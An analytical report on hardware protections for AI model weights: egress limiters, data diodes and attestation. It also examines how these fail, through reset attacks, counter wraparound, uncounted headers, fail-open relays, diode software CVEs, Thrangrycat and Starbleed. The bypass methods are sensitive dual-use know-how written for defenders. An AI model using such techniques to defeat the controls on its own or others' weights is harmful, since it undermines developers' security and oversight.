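# Whether hardware-enforced protections for AI model weights move vulnerabilities into firmware and silicon

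## What do hardware-enforced protections for model weights rest on?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and developers usually store them as very large files. Anyone who copies those files and can rent enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) treated the weights as the first asset to guard, because a thief who has them gets the result of huge spending on chips, data and research without paying for it.

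Developers guard weights mainly with software, such as access rules, encryption and alarms. Most of these protections depend on the servers' operating systems, and an intruder who controls an operating system can usually disable them. This has led to interest in hardware-enforced protections, which are separate devices or circuits that should keep working whatever software the servers run. The main ones are the egress limiter, the data diode and attestation. But these also rely on chips, which carry out logic that people wrote, compiled and shipped. That logic may contain mistakes, or somebody may have tampered with it. It is therefore unclear whether hardware-enforced protections remove weaknesses or only move them to parts of the system that few people inspect.

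### Large files, small answers

The approach depends on model weights being far larger than most things a spy wants from a network. Most of those things, such as emails or source code, are small enough to hide in ordinary traffic. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, while a 2-terabyte (TB) file is as big as some 670 million such pages. According to RAND, an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, its structure before training, but frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent.

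An egress limiter caps how much data can leave a protected network per unit of time. For example, a room of servers that hold a model and answer customers' questions might have one cable leading out, with a small box on it that counts bytes. When the day's allowance is gone, the box stops forwarding data. An intruder who controls every server in the room still can't get more than the allowance through the box. One common design, the token bucket, uses a counter that fills at a steady rate up to a ceiling and drops by one for each byte that leaves. When the counter reaches zero, nothing passes. The ceiling allows short bursts, while the fill rate limits the long-run total.

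A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. The usual optical version has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side, and no part that could send light back. OPSWAT, which sells these devices, describes an AI system that has no route to the internet and receives approved software packages through a diode.

That arrangement suits a model with no outside users. If customers need answers from the model, a diode that only admits data blocks those answers along with the weights. Reversing the diode or adding an outward one does not help much, because a diode controls the direction of data but not its volume. An outward diode running at 10 gigabits per second would pass a 2 TB file in about 27 minutes. Outputs therefore need a limiter, and diodes are mostly useful for incoming traffic.

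Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what hardware and software a machine is running. It stops an attack only if someone else acts on it. As the machine starts up, the chip computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of code before that code runs, then signs the list of fingerprints with a private key that never leaves the chip. A developer who wants to run a model on rented servers can check the signature, compare the fingerprints with the expected ones, and only then send the key that decrypts the weights. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, pairs attestation with isolated memory in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's own operating system.

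### What a cap buys

The arithmetic is a division. If the file has size $S$, the limiter lets out $B$ bytes per second, and the thief can first shrink the file by a factor $c$, the theft takes at least

$$T = \frac{S}{c \cdot B}.$$

Sending a 2 TB file without compression at 100 kilobytes per second (kB/s) takes $2 \times 10^{12} / 10^{5} = 2 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, or about 231 days. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) assumed that the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 are 2 TB and calculated that sending them at one gigabyte (GB) a day would take 2,000 days.

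The factor $c$ makes these figures somewhat less reliable, because a thief only needs the weights in a form that can be unpacked later, even if that form doesn't run fast. Brown and Mazeika reported in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024) that compression designed for theft could reach 16-fold with little loss.

| Cap on outgoing data | 2 TB as stored | 2 TB after 16-fold compression |
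|---|---|---|
| 100 MB a day | 20,000 days | 1,250 days |
| 1 GB a day | 2,000 days | 125 days |
| 100 kB/s (8.64 GB a day) | 231 days | 14 days |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 30 hours |
| 1 TB a day | 2 days | 3 hours |

The 16-fold reduction is presumably measured from full-precision weights, so a file the developer already stores at 4 or 8 bits per number would shrink by less. Even so, anyone quoting the 231-day figure should probably quote the 14-day figure too. The later *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) lists countermeasures besides egress limits, including making weights harder to compress.

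The cap also cannot be set below what customers need. The 2026 post *text compression can help secure model weights* puts OpenAI's text output at roughly 1 TB a day and a frontier model at roughly 1 TB, so a limiter set just above normal traffic would delay theft of the weights by only about a day. A commenter on the post used public token counts to estimate 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and gave the same range for the weights. These are outsiders' guesses, but in both, a popular model's daily output is similar in size to its weights.

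The post accompanies a paper on how to lower the floor. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's answers can be compressed before they cross the limiter. Their method keeps a weaker model, whose theft would not matter much, on both sides of the limiter. The weaker model predicts each next word of the answer, so only the information needed to correct its predictions has to cross. With adapters tuned to the subject, this cut real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, and then compressing the result, cut mathematics and coding answers to about 3%.

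With 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of raw text a day, the formula gives a theft time of about 11 days at 9% and 33 days at 3%. If the thief achieves the full 16-fold compression, these times fall to 17 hours and 2 days. Rinberg and colleagues also tried a far more extreme scheme, not yet practical for a product, in which the weak model generates yes-or-no questions and the strong one returns ten single-bit answers. On harder benchmarks, this solved only 7% to 38% of the problems that the weak model had failed and the strong one could solve.

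All of these times are pessimistic because they assume that the thief gets the whole channel. A thief who fills the channel crowds out every customer, and somebody would notice a day of failed requests. To stay hidden, the thief has to use spare capacity or hide data inside genuine answers, and at a tenth of the cap the theft takes ten times as long. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) restricts the thief further by requiring that each message leaving an inference server (a machine that runs the finished model) match a request that came in. So a cap alone makes theft impractical only where legitimate output is tiny. For a model with many users, it mostly gives people time to notice and react.

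### From a blog post to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for upload limits at length in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt hoped the limits could prevent exfiltration, not just delay it. If a model's total output over its lifetime stayed close to the size of its weights, a developer could in principle set a cap on total uploads that was too low for the weights to be sent out.

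In the supporting sketch, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or $8 \times 10^{14}$ tokens in total (a token is a word or part of one). At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books compress to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token they take up 100 TB, the same as the weights. A small experiment in the post's appendix got below 1 bit, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further work. The model sizes people were discussing in 2026, 1 to 10 TB, are also far below 100 TB. The lifetime version of the argument therefore looks weak today for a model that serves the public.

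Greenblatt's engineering suggestions have held up better. They include an upload cable that physically cannot carry data quickly, one-way cables for incoming data, and optical-fibre splitters feeding several independent monitors. Some monitors would be made using unusual processes, in case conventionally made ones contain backdoors. Greenblatt, who disclaimed security expertise, gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply force attackers to break physical security, and about a 60% chance that limiting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

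A commenter defending the post described the outward-facing part more concretely. The inference machines would sit on a local network, and a single extremely basic machine would link them to the outside. This machine would be an embedded device or a programmable chip with no operating system, and it would offer a handful of operations such as inference and fine-tuning. The commenter conceded that someone who had tampered with the inference machines' hardware could still exchange coded messages with them through this link.

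In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave its systems. *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. The company expected to reach limits so low that stealing model weights before detection would be very difficult. Building the controls also forced staff to work out what data was leaving the systems and why, which is useful even if the limits are imperfect.

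The most demanding version of these protections is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft dated March 2026 and published as a paper that May. It covers Security Level 5, the highest of the levels RAND devised, where the adversary is a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. The standard calls for keeping the weights inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection, and requires a physical limit on the bandwidth out of each enclave. That limit is meant to be "the hard cap that bounds exfiltration risk even if other mechanisms are bypassed".

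Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap, which each organisation sets from the size of its models and the threats it expects. They state that the models must be much larger than the outputs that need to cross, and that where this is not true, the organisation must rely on other controls. This premise is safer for their main case, a laboratory that uses its models internally for research, than for a public chatbot company, because the laboratory can leave a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and let out only results. However, any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

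### Down through one limiter

A hardware-enforced limiter has several layers. Suppose, for example, that it is a circuit board with a fibre socket at each end and a single programmable chip between them.

The outermost parts are the cable and the optics. A cable alone rarely sets a useful cap, because the speed of a link depends mostly on the electronics at its ends. Even 10-megabit Ethernet, very slow by current standards, could carry 2 TB in under 19 days. A cap of 100 kB/s requires an old-fashioned serial line or a device that counts the data passing through. The plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light often has its own microcontroller, a small single-chip computer that runs one fixed program.

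The byte counter here runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits are configured after manufacture. An engineer writes the counter at register-transfer level (RTL), in source code that describes digital logic, and the chip vendor's software translates it into a bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA. The counter also depends on the vendor's fixed circuits, which other engineers wrote in RTL and a factory etched into silicon. A malicious change to those circuits, in the design or the manufacture, is called a hardware Trojan. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that bypass every other security mechanism.

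Most FPGAs are blank when the power comes on. In many designs, the boot ROM, a small program fixed permanently in the silicon, fetches the bitstream from a nearby memory chip, checks its signature and loads it. The boot ROM is a root of trust, meaning that every later check assumes it works correctly and nothing checks it. Because it is permanent, intruders can't rewrite it, but the manufacturer can't repair it either.

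A limiter also depends on its bitstream or, if the designer chose a microcontroller, on its firmware, the low-level code that starts a device and runs its components. For AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, Thiergart and colleagues insist on signed firmware because firmware implements all the other protections. Someone who can replace it can turn off both memory isolation and attestation. The same reasoning applies to a limiter, because changing one number in the bitstream could raise the cap a thousandfold.

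Two of the layers exist for the owner's convenience. Staff use a management port to set the cap, read the counter and diagnose faults, and many chips also have a debugging port for factory testing. The update tool is a program on an engineer's computer that prepares and signs new bitstreams. A thief who takes over that computer or steals the signing key can make the device accept a malicious file without finding any flaw in the device.

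Finally, the protections rest on a chain of suppliers: the board maker, the chip vendor, the factory, the design software company and the couriers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for the US government to map this chain for AI hardware, down to shipping routes and handling, to find the points where someone could tamper with a part.

A protection's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For this limiter, that includes most of the items above. For attestation the base is larger, since it includes the accelerator, its keys and firmware, and sometimes another company's processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor. The US standards institute NIST (2022) calls the physical platform the first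 layer of any layered defence and says it helps ensure that higher layers can be trusted. An error in the platform therefore affects every layer above it.

### Little to attack, or flaws out of sight

Supporters of limiters answer that the size of the trusted computing base matters more than its existence. Nevo puts the code held by leading AI laboratories at up to billions of lines, which is too much to ever make free of errors. A limiter has one simple task. In the discussion of the 2026 compression post, a defender of the idea estimated that the rate-limiting code should take fewer than 200 lines, or that the width of a wire could set the limit with no code at all. One person can read 200 lines in an afternoon. The device also doesn't need to interpret the data, so it can't make mistakes in parsing file formats or checking passwords. On this view, a developer replaces a huge, constantly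 changing attack surface with one small enough to test exhaustively, or perhaps even prove correct.

Sceptics reply that the 200 lines are only the part the developer wrote. The limiter also depends on the boot ROM, the vendor's fixed circuits, the translation software and the optical module, and the buyer generally cannot inspect any of these. When researchers find a flaw in popular server software, they usually give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws, and a patch can follow within days. A specialised limiter may have only a few dozen customers, and no outside researcher may ever have examined one. Monitoring software does not run on it, so a compromise leaves few traces. A mistake in the silicon stays until somebody replaces the chip. Because the limiter is supposed to hold when all other controls have failed, its owner may well relax those controls.

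Whether an attacker can exploit a hardware flaw depends largely on their access. Some attacks on chips require physical access, such as fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's power, clock or surroundings to cause an error the attacker can use. An intruder who controls only the servers can only send packets to the limiter. If the chip counts those packets without interpreting them, the intruder may have no way to reach a flaw in its boot ROM. But if the management port is on the same network as the servers, the intruder may need only a login to reach that flaw.

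## How can an egress limiter or a data diode itself fail?

An intruder who controls the servers behind a protective device has up to four ways to reach it, depending on the design: the data it forwards, its management port, its update path, and its power supply or reset line. The table ranks four designs from the fewest parts to trust to the most.

| Design | What enforces the rule | Data path | Management port | Update path | Power and reset |
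|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical diode with no return path | The port facing the receiving network cannot take in data | Interprets nothing | None | None | Switching the power can signal very slowly |
| FPGA diode that filters protocols | Circuits set by a bitstream | Reads packet headers, sometimes contents | Often a separate network port | New bitstreams or circuit modules | Reset reloads the bitstream |
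| Microcontroller that counts bytes | A program and a stored number | Handles each packet, or reads another chip's counter | Usually a serial or network port | New firmware | Reset may clear the count |
| Setting on a network card or switch | A value written by a driver or operating system | Full networking software | Remote login | Regular vendor firmware | Restart may restore old settings |

### From bare optics to a software setting

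The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, from the Dutch company Fox Crypto, contains no programmable logic, firmware, software or memory, according to *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023). A photocell on the sending side turns light into an electrical signal, and a light source on the receiving side turns the signal back into light. The port on the receiving side cannot turn incoming light into an electrical signal, so data cannot travel back through it. The device also has no code that a malicious packet could exploit and no settings that it could change.

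Even so, the device could leak data in one way. Ordinary network equipment doesn't use a link until it detects light from the other end, so the diode shines a light back at the sending network. Someone on the receiving side who could switch the diode's power on and off could make that light blink, and a partner on the sending side could read the blinks as bits. A diode that guards model weights lets data into the protected network, so that network is on the receiving side and the blinks would carry secrets out. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that nobody can control from the receiving network.

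At one bit per second, a 2 TB file would take about 500,000 years to leak this way, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. Leaking the key matters if encrypted weights also travel by another route, such as the drives that Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers, because a thief who has already copied one of those drives needs only the key.

An FPGA diode blocks return traffic with a circuit defined by a file, called a bitstream, rather than with a port that cannot receive. *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes*, by Dahlstrom and Taylor, describes a device sold by Dahlstrom's company, Web Sensing, that has a single FPGA between two Ethernet sockets. In its simplest version, the outgoing circuit passes only packets that use UDP, a protocol that needs no replies, and the incoming circuit has no internal connections. The circuit board is wired in both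 directions, so only the bitstream makes the device one-way, and a different bitstream would turn it into a two-way link.

Dahlstrom and Taylor point out that the device runs no software, which rules out many familiar attacks. However, engineers write its circuits as C or C++ programs, which a tool converts into hardware, so a mistake in the program's logic becomes a mistake in the circuit. A third Ethernet socket, the back channel, carries monitoring data, and new filter modules can also be installed through it while the device is running. Anyone who controls that socket and can get a module accepted decides which way data flows. The design's Artix-7 chips also belong to the family whose bitstream protection the Starbleed attack broke in 2020.

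The filters can get complicated. A full checker for JSON, a common text format for structured data, has about 325 grammar rules and 689 internal states, and takes up 1.46 megabytes of the chip's memory. These automatically built checkers test only whether a message is well formed, so engineers add C functions by hand to test whether its values make sense. Each addition gives an intruder more logic to probe with chosen packets. The 200-line limiter from the earlier argument has none of this extra logic.

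Owl Cyber Defense's *Hardware-Based Filtering* describes a safer way to manage such a device. Only a separate administrative processor can load a new configuration. That processor often has no network access, and the signing key is stored elsewhere. The company also argues that FPGAs are safer than ordinary processors because they have a finite number of possible states. This argument is weak because an ordinary processor's states are also finite, and 1.46 megabytes of memory alone has about $2^{12,000,000}$ possible states. In the same design, software on a supporting processor prepares and labels the data before the FPGA checks it, so the data path still includes some software.

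How a byte-counting microcontroller fails largely depends on where it sits. If every byte has to pass through it, a crash stops the traffic, and the chip's low speed also limits the transfer rate. But small microcontrollers can't keep up with fast links, so an engineer may prefer to put one beside a faster chip that carries the traffic. The microcontroller then reads the byte count and signals the faster chip to stop when the allowance is used up. In that layout, a microcontroller crash leaves the line open. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "hardware-enforced rate limiting" but don't specify a device, so an engineer could claim that either layout meets the standard.

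A limit set on a server's own network card is the weakest of these protections, because an intruder who controls the server usually controls the driver that writes the setting. A limit set on a switch is safer because the switch is a separate machine, but it still depends on an operating system with user accounts, remote login and regular security patches, which is the kind of software a limiter was meant to avoid relying on.

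*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a similar system, built to check that a cluster of AI chips is not secretly training a model. A program on each server read the network byte counters and sent them to a database. Somebody would have to vouch that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered the figures, and an intruder who controls the servers could undermine both. The database took a sample only every 15 seconds. The experiment's 100 Gbit/s link could carry 2 TB in 160 seconds, so if an alarm sounded at the first sample, staff would have less than two and a half minutes to cut the link.

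Sarbakysh and Moskvin also consider a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), which would stretch the theft to 23 days. Loading a model onto the chips at the start of a job exceeded that limit. Because loading moves the weights themselves, an egress limiter would have to exempt only incoming data. They mention a separate prototype by Amodo that sets limits on network cards with their own processors, which is an improvement if the server cannot reprogram the card.

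### Ways to break a cap

An egress limiter that counts outgoing data can miscount it. Redwood Research published the view that upload limits are "relatively simple to enforce", and *text compression can help secure model weights* describes a physical limit that holds even when an adversary has fully compromised the system. Both claims are reasonable for a connection that is physically slow, but they don't rule out errors in a device that has to count.

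An egress limiter can fail by counting only the contents of each packet and not the header, which carries addresses and other routing details. A 10 Gbit/s Ethernet line can carry up to 14.88 million minimum-size packets a second. A thief who can choose 20 bytes in each header could therefore send out nearly 300 MB a second uncounted, or 2 TB in under two hours. The limiter should count everything on the wire, or discard the incoming headers and write its own.

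The counter can also be too small. A 32-bit byte counter, a common size, returns to zero after about 4.3 GB. If the daily quota is 8.64 GB, the count never reaches it and the limiter never closes. An engineer who set the quota to 1 GB to shorten the test would miss this fault, because the limiter would close as expected. A 64-bit counter on a 10 Gbit/s line would take more than 450 years to return to zero.

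Restarting the device may be the easiest attack on a badly designed limiter. Suppose that the limiter allows 8.64 GB a day, equivalent to 100 kB/s, and keeps the running total in memory that clears on reset. The thief needs

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{8.64 \times 10^{9}} \approx 232$$

daily quotas to move a 2 TB file. With about 232 resets, one a minute, that takes roughly four hours instead of 231 days.

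This attack works only on a fast line, because passing 8.64 GB in a minute requires about 1.15 Gbit/s. If the outgoing socket were physically limited to 10 Mbit/s, the theft would take more than 18 days, however often the limiter restarted. A smaller allowance also slows the theft. A token bucket that fills at 100 kB/s, holds at most 10 MB and starts full would pass 16 MB in each minute between resets, so the theft would take 87 days. A designer who anticipates the flaw can easily avoid it by starting the bucket empty, so that the thief gains nothing from resets. Customers would then lose only a moment's service after a genuine restart.

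An intruder might cause a reset through a command on the management port, a remotely controlled power strip, or a packet that crashes the limiter's program. A crash in this limiter would expose the weights, although engineers often treat crashes as minor faults that interrupt service without exposing data.

| Limiter on a 10 Gbit/s line | 2 TB as stored | 2 TB after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
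| Works as intended at 100 kB/s | 231 days | 14 days |
| 10 MB token bucket, starting full, reset every minute | 87 days | 5 days |
| Daily quota of 8.64 GB, reset every minute | 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20 bytes of each header go uncounted | 2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Complete bypass, or a counter that wraps before the quota | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |

Some devices that sit in the middle of a network line are designed to fail open: when the power fails, a relay joins their two sockets and traffic bypasses the protection completely. Manufacturers build them this way because most customers would rather lose the protection than the connection. In an egress limiter, such a relay would let anyone who controls the power remove the cap on outgoing data. An optical data diode fails closed because its light source goes dark without power.

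The limit may also be writable, because staff need to raise a cap as traffic grows and engineers like to be able to switch a filter off for testing. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues describe a checker that drops malformed messages in one mode and passes everything in another. Their JSON checker processes about 24 Mbit/s, so 2 TB would take nearly eight days even if every message were well formed. Switching to passthrough mode removes both the filter and this accidental speed limit, and their 1 Gbit/s Ethernet link could then carry the same 2 TB in about four and a half hours.

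A thief can also bypass the device by using another route. The security claims for the Fort Fox diode assume that diodes pointing in the same direction are the only connection between the two networks. A forgotten maintenance cable breaks that assumption even if the diode works correctly, and the Security Level 5 draft deliberately includes a second route, encrypted drives. The limits on parallel lines also add up, so ten lines capped at 100 kB/s each give a thief 1 MB/s.

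Some companies sell the second route. Waterfall Security's *Technology and Products* describes a "Secure Bypass" for remote access by trusted insiders, and the FLIP, a one-way gateway whose direction can be physically reversed for scheduled updates. These suit factories and power plants, which occasionally need to let in updates or remote users. If an AI developer used a reversible diode for incoming data, each reversal would open an outward path with no cap on volume. At 1 Gbit/s, five one-hour reversals would be enough to send out 2 TB.

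Data can also leak through timing, but much more slowly. Dahlstrom and Taylor describe Turnstile, a patented circuit that intercepts the receiver's acknowledgement and creates a new response to tell the sender that a transfer has arrived. They say that no information passes back. But the sender still learns whether the receiver acknowledged the transfer, and a compromised receiver could use that choice to send one bit per transfer. At 1,000 transfers a second, 2 TB would take about 500 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Timing channels are therefore a serious threat to keys and passwords but hardly a threat to the weight files.

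### Flaws in the computers on either side

Diodes usually come with software, because most network programs expect replies and a diode can't deliver them. A server on the sending side replies in place of the destination and sends the data through the diode, and a server on the receiving side rebuilds it. The clearest published flaws are in these servers.

In July 2022, Ianis Bernard of NATO reported several vulnerabilities in the software that accompanies the Fox diode. Fox-IT's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) describes two of them as exploitable mistakes in handling input. In one, a specially made packet could cause a division by zero and crash the receiving server. The other was a path traversal, in which a program accepts a file name that leads outside the folder it is supposed to write to. Fox-IT also replaced an outdated library and completed the fixes by 26 August, about six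 weeks after Bernard reported the vulnerabilities.

The path traversal flaw allowed a remote attacker to write files anywhere on the receiving server and use them to run code there, without any action by a user, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-47526 Detail* (2023). Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2022-47526* (2023). Fox-IT maintained that no data could have leaked in any scenario.

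These accounts are compatible, because the diode's one-way element was still working. For model weights, though, the receiving server is inside the protected network. An attacker who exploited the flaw could have come in through the diode and run code close to the weights. They could not have sent anything back through the diode, but could have looked for another exit, such as the line with the egress limiter, which would then have had to contain them.

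Another product, DataFlowX's DataDiodeX, had a path traversal flaw in versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.1.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024) rates it 7.5 (high). The US entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-6445 Detail*, does not identify the faulty component. The flaw was almost certainly in the software on one side of the diode, since an optical link alone has no file names or folders.

Real attackers have also got through a product that connects separated networks. *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), a joint advisory from South Korea's intelligence service (NIS) and Britain's cybersecurity agency (NCSC), describes how North Korean hackers infected an internet-connected computer through a news site in March 2023. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the linking product, and its data synchronisation function copied their malicious code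 to the internal network.

The code then tried to contact its operators from inside, but the linking system's security policy blocked the attempt. NIS and NCSC said large amounts of internal information could otherwise have leaked. The barrier against inbound code failed but the outbound one held, although the advisory does not establish that hardware enforced either. The advisory recommends controlling access to the system's administrator page, which raises the same problem as the management port, in a product already in use.

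Three cases are too few to estimate how often such products fail. They also come from the parts that outside researchers can examine most easily, and a fault in an optical module or an FPGA could go unnoticed for longer. Still, the flaws were where the designs would suggest, in the programs that handle files and packets, and none of the published flaws reversed an optical link.

### Claims of absolute protection

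Sellers describe these devices less carefully than the engineers who write the security documents. The distributor Becolve advertises that the Fox diode "guarantees the absolute protection" of assets and classified networks. Waterfall Security's *Unbreachable Access to OT Data* calls inbound cyberattacks through the company's gateway "physically impossible" (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run machinery). Both companies cite certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate security products. Its grades run from EAL1 to EAL7 and mainly reflect how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design and the developer's evidence.

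The Fox diode is certified at EAL7+, the highest grade with some additions. Its official certification report, *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023), confirms that the device contains no software and that the evaluators found no signal crossing in the wrong direction. In ten days of their own testing, the evaluators measured, among other things, how much of a signal on the receiving side could reach the power connections, which is a sensible check given the risk of leaks through the power supply.

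Ton also describes the device as "critically dependent" on its surroundings and on secure delivery. The buyer has to check that nobody has tampered with the unit, protect the power supply and rule out other connections. The phrase "absolute protection" omits these conditions. The certificate also covers only the hardware. The same diode already had a certificate from 2018 when Bernard found the flaws in its companion software, and those flaws did not make the certificate inaccurate.

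Waterfall's WF-600 gateway has a lower overall grade, EAL4+, but its evaluation included the same top level of vulnerability analysis as the Fox diode's. Brown (2025), in *WF-600 Waterfall-Security Unidirectional Security Gateway, revision F*, reports two and a half weeks of attack testing and no exploitable vulnerabilities. The gateway contains firmware for tasks such as controlling the lights on its front panel, but a laser and a photocell enforce the direction of data flow. The developer tested that data could not flow backwards with either a valid or an invalid software image installed. This supports Waterfall's narrower claim that compromised gateway software cannot make the hardware send data backwards.

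The certificate does not cover the software that connects the gateway to each network, although that software is in the same cabinet. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, a Danish maker with an EAL7+ diode, likewise states that its certification applies to the hardware platform. A buyer who reads only the grade could easily assume that it covers the whole product.

Waterfall's promise also covers data flow in the wrong direction for an AI developer. Its usual customer wants to send readings out of a power plant and let no commands in. The same arrangement around a model would block incoming commands but not the theft of the weights. The Fox and Waterfall certificates cover the direction of data flow but not a cap on its volume, so a developer who buys an egress limiter would need separate evidence that the counter, its resets and its settings work, perhaps including a mathematical proof of the rule.

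## How have FPGAs and microcontrollers in security devices been broken?

An egress limiter with a correct counter can still fail if someone changes the bitstream or firmware that does the counting. Researchers have broken several other security devices built on the same kinds of chip, and their detailed descriptions are the clearest evidence of how this happens.

### Cisco's Trust Anchor

Cisco's Trust Anchor module, introduced in 2013, checks a router's software every time the router starts, so that an intruder who has altered the software cannot keep control after a restart. In *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, Kataria, Housley and colleagues studied the module in the ASR 1001-X router, where it is a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA.

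After loading its bitstream, the FPGA gives the router's main processor its first startup code and checks the bootloader, the program that runs next. If someone has altered the bootloader, the FPGA restarts the processor after about 100 seconds.

But nothing checked the FPGA's own bitstream. The Spartan-6 could not authenticate it, and the router's operating system included an update tool that would write any file to the memory chip holding the bitstream. An intruder with root access, meaning full control of the operating system, could therefore rewrite the component that was supposed to detect tampering.

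Changing the checking logic would have been difficult because Xilinx does not publish the full bitstream format. Kataria and colleagues instead changed the settings for the pins, the metal contacts that connect the FPGA to other chips. A Spartan-6 has tens of thousands of logic cells but only 150 to 550 pins. By altering 15 bytes of the bitstream, plus the checksums that covered them, they stopped the FPGA from restarting the processor, so it could still detect an altered bootloader but could no longer respond. The same change blocked later updates to the bitstream, so the owner could not repair the module in the normal way.

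A limiter in which a microcontroller signals a faster chip to stop could have the same weak point if the signal travels through one pin. An intruder who can hold that pin at "go" can bypass the limit without understanding the counting program. Letting the faster chip pass traffic only while it receives a regular signal would be somewhat safer, because a dead pin would then stop the traffic.

The attack, known as Thrangrycat, requires root access, which normally belongs to a few administrators, but Kataria and colleagues also found a flaw in the router's web interface that let a user pass commands to the operating system. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019), someone who could log in to that interface remotely could combine the two flaws to run commands as root and permanently bypass the startup checks. Fixing the web interface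 alone would not have stopped the attack, because any other way of getting root access would also have worked. Kataria and colleagues list seven other Cisco flaws disclosed since 2018 that might have provided one.

Cisco prepared updates for dozens of products, some scheduled for as late as October 2019, five months after the disclosure. Kataria and colleagues argue that a proper fix needs new hardware, because the module tries "to achieve immutability through reprogrammable hardware". Such routers can stay in service for 10 to 20 years. The argument for new hardware is strongest for FPGAs that cannot authenticate a bitstream at all. Many other FPGAs can, but the check is reliable only if the maker designed it correctly.

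### Starbleed

Owners of Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs can encrypt the bitstream with a key stored inside the chip, and the chip is supposed to reject any altered file. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, published by Ender, Moradi and Paar in April 2020, showed that anyone with the encrypted bitstream and access to the chip's configuration port could make the chip decrypt the file, and could then load a forged one. The flaw is known as Starbleed.

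The encryption works on one block of data at a time and mixes each block with the one before it. If $C_i$ is encrypted block number $i$, the chip recovers the readable block $P_i$ as

$$P_i = D_K(C_i) \oplus C_{i-1},$$

where $D_K$ means decryption with the secret key $K$, and $\oplus$ flips each bit of the first value wherever the second has a 1. Flipping a bit of $C_{i-1}$ therefore flips the same bit of $P_i$, and this requires no knowledge of the key. Xilinx documents the commands at the start of a bitstream, so the researchers could work out which bits would turn a harmless command into one that copied decrypted data to a readable register.

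Bitstreams also carry an authentication code that reveals such changes, but the 7-series chips execute the commands before checking the code. By the time a chip finds the mismatch and resets itself, the decrypted data is in a register that the reset doesn't clear. The chip uses that register to find a backup bitstream when an update fails, so its contents have to survive a reset.

Each attempt takes 7.9 milliseconds and reveals 32 bits. At that rate, revealing a complete bitstream for one Kintex-7 chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes. The paper's estimates for three chips in the Artix-7 family, which Dahlstrom and Taylor used in their diode, range from 41 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

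Xilinx had also put the key for the authentication code inside the encrypted bitstream, so anyone who broke the encryption could produce a valid code for a malicious file. For an egress limiter, forgery is a more serious problem than exposure of the design, because a byte counter's design does not need to be secret but a forged bitstream could remove the cap.

The researchers told Xilinx about the flaw on 24 September 2019. The company confirmed it the next day and said it could not be patched without changing the silicon. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) states that only replacing the chips would remove the risk. At the time, the 7-series accounted for about 35% of Xilinx's revenue.

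In *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren't as Bad as You Think* (Electronic Design, 2020), William Wong accepted the findings but thought the press had exaggerated the danger. Wong argued that reaching a configuration port over a network is hard, and that someone holding the device has other ways to attack it. The standard FPGA boards in data centres also used newer Xilinx chips that Starbleed did not affect.

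Wong's point about access holds for a limiter whose configuration port has no connection to the servers. But many products use a microcontroller to load the FPGA, and an intruder who takes over a networked microcontroller also gains access to the port. Ender and colleagues warned of remote attacks on this arrangement.

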